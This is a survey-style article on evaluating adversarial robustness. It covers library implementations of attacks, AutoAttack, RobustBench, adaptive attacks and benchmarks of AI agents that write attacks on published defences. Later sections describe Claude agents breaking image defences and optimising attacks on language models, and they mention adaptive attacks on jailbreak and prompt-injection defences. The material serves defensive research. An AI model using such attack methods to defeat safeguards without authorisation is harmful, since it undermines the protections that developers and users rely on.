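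Some of the low scores come from how the implementations use their passes. Most default to 10,000 steps and repeat the run to find $c$, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the runs to fit the benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes per image, which puts the attack at a disadvantage against faster methods. On the undefended network, ART's version made only 475 forward passes because it used about three backward passes for each one, while AdvLib's made 999. Torchattacks' version stopped after 201 forward passes, having used about a fifth of its allowance.

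A score in the sixties may not mean that an attack works at all. By the published formula, an attack that never succeeds should score 0, but Torchattacks' version of Auto-PGD scored 66.2% on the undefended network, even though it stopped after one forward pass and computed no gradients. The same library's Carlini–Wagner attack scored lower.

Success rates with no limit on distance show the failures more clearly. The network with masked gradients already misclassifies about 34.5% of clean images. Foolbox's version of the attack raised this to 99.3%, AdvLib's to 94.8%, CleverHans's to 59.8%, Torchattacks' to 51.4% and ART's to only 36.9%. Under this budget, a designer using ART would have found that the network still classified 63% of images correctly when the attack had no size limit, while one using Foolbox would have found less than 1%.

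The original $L_\infty$ attack, one of the weakest in the benchmark, also gave very uneven results. AdvLib's version succeeded on every image against two adversarially trained networks, but scored 94.9% on one and only 0.6% on the other, where it must have changed the images far more than necessary. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the top attacks rescale or project the gradient, so the gradient's size does not determine the step size.

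Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise researchers to audit an implementation before relying on it, and list the number of restarts and the choice of loss among the details that can change a result. In their example for restarts, ART's version of Auto-PGD for $L_1$ used five random starts where the original used one, ran out of passes, and scored 26% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 91% for the original.

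The example for the effect of the loss is less convincing. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% in $L_\infty$ and AdvLib's version scored 97%, and Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy while AdvLib defaults to DLR. But on CIFAR-10, the original averaged 97.5%, slightly more than AdvLib's 96.2%. In other ImageNet tests, scores with different losses were only about a point apart, so the 58-point difference probably has another cause, such as how the two programs used their passes.

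## From one attack to standard ensembles and adaptive tests

A designer who tested a defence with PGD in 2019 still had to choose the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and any poor choice could make the defence look stronger than it was. Croce and Hein attribute much of this problem to two common choices, a fixed step size and cross-entropy. They also object that most designers used only PGD and weaker versions of it, so a defence that stopped one of these attacks could stop the others too.

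Running PGD for longer does not make up for a bad step size. In 1,000-step runs on TRADES networks and networks by Mądry and colleagues, PGD's loss tended to level off early, at a lower value than Auto-PGD reached in the same number of steps. The number of steps in a published test is therefore a poor measure of the attack's strength.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance. The user supplies a model, test images and a limit on the perturbation size, and an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds.

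### The four attacks

| Attack | What it optimises | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | $z_t - z_y$, divided by another logit difference | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Distance to the boundary $z_t = z_y$ | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | $\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

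Auto-PGD checks its progress at fixed points and halves its step size if progress has stalled. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Progress counts as stalled if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the attack kept its step size at the last check and has not improved on its highest loss since. Because the steps start large and get smaller, a run begins by exploring the ball and ends with small adjustments around one point.

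The second and third attacks target, one at a time, the nine wrong classes with the largest logits on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. FAB searches for the smallest change that changes the classification, and AutoAttack counts the result as a success if it lies within $\varepsilon$. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version of FAB because the untargeted one needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet.

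Square Attack uses only the network's output scores. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, moving the values to the edge of the allowed perturbation ball, and keeps the change if the loss improves. Because the search uses no gradients, a defence that masks them does not directly hinder it.

Three of the four attacks use differences of logits, and the first uses probabilities. Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy because it is widely used and because it did best against randomised defences.

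### Results in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The remaining model had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 52.81% its designers had reported using a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

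Four attacks together will usually break a few more images than one, so a drop of two or three points does not mean that the original test was badly flawed. A drop of 30 points means that the original attack was failing. The table gives robust accuracy under each attack for five of the models.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
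| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, MNIST | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% | 97.35% |

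Targeted DLR was the most reliable attack. It was within 12 points of the best of the four attacks on every model, whereas cross-entropy was up to 89 points weaker than the best, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. DLR had an advantage over cross-entropy in this comparison because it had nine runs per image and cross-entropy had one.

The k-winners-take-all network shows why the set includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the gradient at one point is useless at the next. FAB failed on every image the network had classified correctly, while the gradient-free attack, a random search, did better than either version of Auto-PGD.

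Croce and Hein had to modify AutoAttack for nine cases with randomised defences. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that the model can classify them correctly on the next random draw. Accuracy under the modified attack was lower than reported in all nine cases, by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

FAB and Square Attack may add nothing on networks that don't mask their gradients. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, reports that these two attacks broke no images on its models that Auto-PGD hadn't already broken.

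Results tables still include the older attacks alongside AutoAttack. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and a 30-step $L_\infty$ attack labelled "C&W". It also reports the worst-case accuracy over those attacks and, separately, accuracy under AutoAttack.

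### RobustBench

AutoAttack's ranking of defences grew into RobustBench, which covers more than 120 models and offers many of them for download. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only models that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and make predictions without running an optimisation. Defences that break these rules often stop gradient-based attacks without making the network more robust.

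For each model, RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has reached. It ranks models by the second figure. The table shows the two leading CIFAR-10 models for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ as of 2026, and some others for comparison.

| Model | Clean images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
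| 2nd: the same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 4th: RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 7th: the same network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| 11th: WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| 16th: the same network with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79th: Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |

The leading model is nearly 30 points more robust than the network by Mądry and colleagues. Both use adversarial training, but the leading model is a much larger network and uses 300 million synthetic training images. None of the entries is newer than 2024.

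MeanSparse is an operation added to a finished network to suppress small variations in its features. Under AutoAttack, it seems to improve two networks by 1.6 and 1.0 points. When the attacker runs Auto-PGD with a smooth stand-in for the operation, both modified networks score lower than the originals do under AutoAttack, by 0.6 and 2.1 points. The neural ODE block, which passes the features through a differential equation, seems to add almost five points. With adversarial examples transferred from the original network, that gain becomes a loss of more than two points.

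Papers can keep citing the AutoAttack figure after it has been corrected. In *VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, Bunzel (2026) still calls the first MeanSparse network the most robust, at 75.28%.

Such large corrections are rare on the list. Only four of the 98 defended models have a best known accuracy more than one point below their AutoAttack figure: the two MeanSparse networks, the one with the neural ODE block, and k-winners-take-all, which falls from 18.50% to 7.40% with more restarts of Square Attack. Adding Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack lowered the accuracy of several others by at most 0.13 points. But most entries show no result from an attack built for that model, so the true number may be higher than four.

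### Why a fixed test can miss a weakness

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends that designers of defences do more than run a standard set of attacks. They should state a precise threat model, release their code, and build an adaptive attack, which is one designed for the particular defence. They should also check that a larger perturbation budget makes the attack more successful, and that a large enough one reduces accuracy to the level of guessing. The paper also recommends using diverse attacks rather than several nearly identical ones.

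Designers largely accepted the advice about adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, designers tested almost no defences this way in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although the designers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

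They needed no new techniques for this, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. They start with gradient descent on a plain loss and add complications only when that fails, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails.

They likewise advise attackers to compute the loss from the whole defence where possible, including any image processing, and to leave out extra terms unless they prove necessary. If an untargeted loss is hard to write down or optimise, targeting one class at a time may be easier. Against a detector, the attacker can take a real image from another class and try to match the network's internal features for it. Above all, a higher loss should always mean a stronger attack. By their own classification, the choice of loss played a part in seven of the thirteen cases. The difficulties in the other six included an unsuitable optimiser and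 a component that the designers' attack had ignored.

Several defences also used adversarial training, and some of these were less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to weak attacks during training, which leave the network vulnerable to stronger ones.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. AutoAttack's limits partly support this. Its attacks need a classifier that returns scores and do not account for a separate rule that rejects suspicious inputs, so it does not cover detectors. The MeanSparse results show that it can also overestimate the robustness of an ordinary classifier with one unusual component.

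### Why use a fixed test at all

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in response to the same failures. They call the 2019 guidelines seminal, but found that even designers who try to follow them can end up with a poor evaluation. Designers have to find the right attack alone, and have little to gain from breaking their own defence. An automatic test removes their choice of attack. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

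The other advantage is that results can be compared. One defence may face an ingenious adaptive attack and another a careless one, so their accuracies do not show which defence is better. RobustBench's maintainers argue that adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardised. In their view, a fixed test is accurate for most models if the benchmark excludes the kinds of defence that the test handles badly. They still invite adaptive evaluations from outsiders, partly to stop designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack.

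The two studies from 2020 overlap enough to test this. Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke were also in Croce and Hein's comparison, and AutoAttack exposed all three with no adaptation except its usual changes for randomness. It reduced accuracy under attack from 52.4% to 18.5% for k-winners-take-all, from 31.4% to zero for the network that Pang and colleagues trained without adversarial examples, and from 40.8% to 18.2% for random masking with reconstruction. A fixed test would therefore have stopped some of these claims before publication. It would not have found the lowest accuracy for k-winners-take-all, since an adaptive attack reduced an adversarially trained version of that defence to 0.16%.

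A fixed test also has to be strong, because applying the same weak test to every model can still rank them in the wrong order. In their 2026 study of 42 pretrained image networks, Huang and colleagues found that one network kept 60.1% of its correct answers under 10 steps of PGD but only 8.4% under 200 steps, while another lost only 2.0 percentage points between the two tests. Across all 42, the share of correct answers kept after 10 steps had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the further loss by 200 steps, so it did not predict which networks would lose the most. The longer test took 41 GPU hours, compared with about two for the shorter one. The networks had no adversarial training and the changes to the images were very small, so the reversals are probably more extreme than among the leading defences.

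### AI agents that write the attacks

If an AI agent can read a defence's code and write a suitable attack, adaptive testing might take almost as little effort as running a fixed test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how close language models were to doing this. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published image defences, most of them in the designers' own research code, and 24 cleaner versions from a self-study course. The agent gets the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter each one, and must return altered images within that limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

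Some of the defences may really be robust, so even a perfect attacker might not score 100%. For example, the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack.

The agent first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and finally extends this to an iterated attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. It failed on 29 defences before the choice of loss or optimiser mattered. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The agent never found the right remedy when a defence had masked gradients that pointed in a useless direction.

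The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* includes a newer model and a combination of several agents. The table also includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the earlier version.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 perform almost equally on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many published defences. The benchmark paper suggests that real research code is much harder to attack than code written for teaching. Some of the defences had published breaks that the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the earlier attack paper did not improve its success much.

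These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. AI agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, and many of the recorded failures were programming failures, so the scores probably understate what current models could do.

Later work has used agents to develop general attack algorithms instead of attacks on one defence. In *Claudini* (2026), Claude repeatedly rewrote the optimiser in an attack on language models. By the 82nd version, the loss was ten times lower than existing methods achieved with automatically tuned settings. *Claudini* proposes that attacks by such agents should become the minimum test for a defence, as Croce and Hein had proposed for AutoAttack.

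Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *MLS-Bench*. They gave agents 140 machine-learning research tasks, including some on attacks, and found them far from reliably beating methods designed by people. The agents were better at tuning known methods than at inventing new ones. This weakness may matter less for testing defences, because Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied with known methods. The 2020 claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" holds for a fixed procedure, but agents that adapt their attacks to the code already succeed against some published defences.

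### Whether small changes are the right thing to measure

Even a perfect test of accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ would leave out much of what a user needs to know, including how much accuracy a defended model loses on clean images. Bunzel compared the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the $L_\infty$ ranking with ordinary models, which were trained without any defence. On clean images, the ranked models were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or similar architectures. The ten most robust models averaged 93.65%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so they made about 13 times as many errors. Bunzel wants designers to report this gap routinely.

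A second objection is that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) acknowledges that adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks, but says it scales poorly with model size and does not transfer across threat models. The maintainers of RobustBench defend the measure by pointing to studies in which adversarially trained networks resisted changes absent from their training, or were easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. Both positions can be right if the protection carries over only partly. Under either position, a high rank for robustness within one $L_\infty$ ball is not good evidence of security against an attacker who can rotate, crop or repaint the image.

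Some researchers instead measure probabilistic robustness, which concerns how likely a small random change is to alter the label. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for this property, which is more natural to measure when the changes come from noise rather than an opponent. It cannot replace a test against attacks, since one of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues fooled on every training image made no errors under larger random noise.

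Much of the field has meanwhile turned to language models, where the dispute about testing continues. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, extend the case for adaptive attacks to defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem on which progress has been slow, often because of careless evaluation. They consider the newer problems harder to solve and less clearly defined. Researchers can easily check whether an attack on an image classifier has changed any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$ and whether the resulting label is wrong, but they often have no equally simple rule for deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful.
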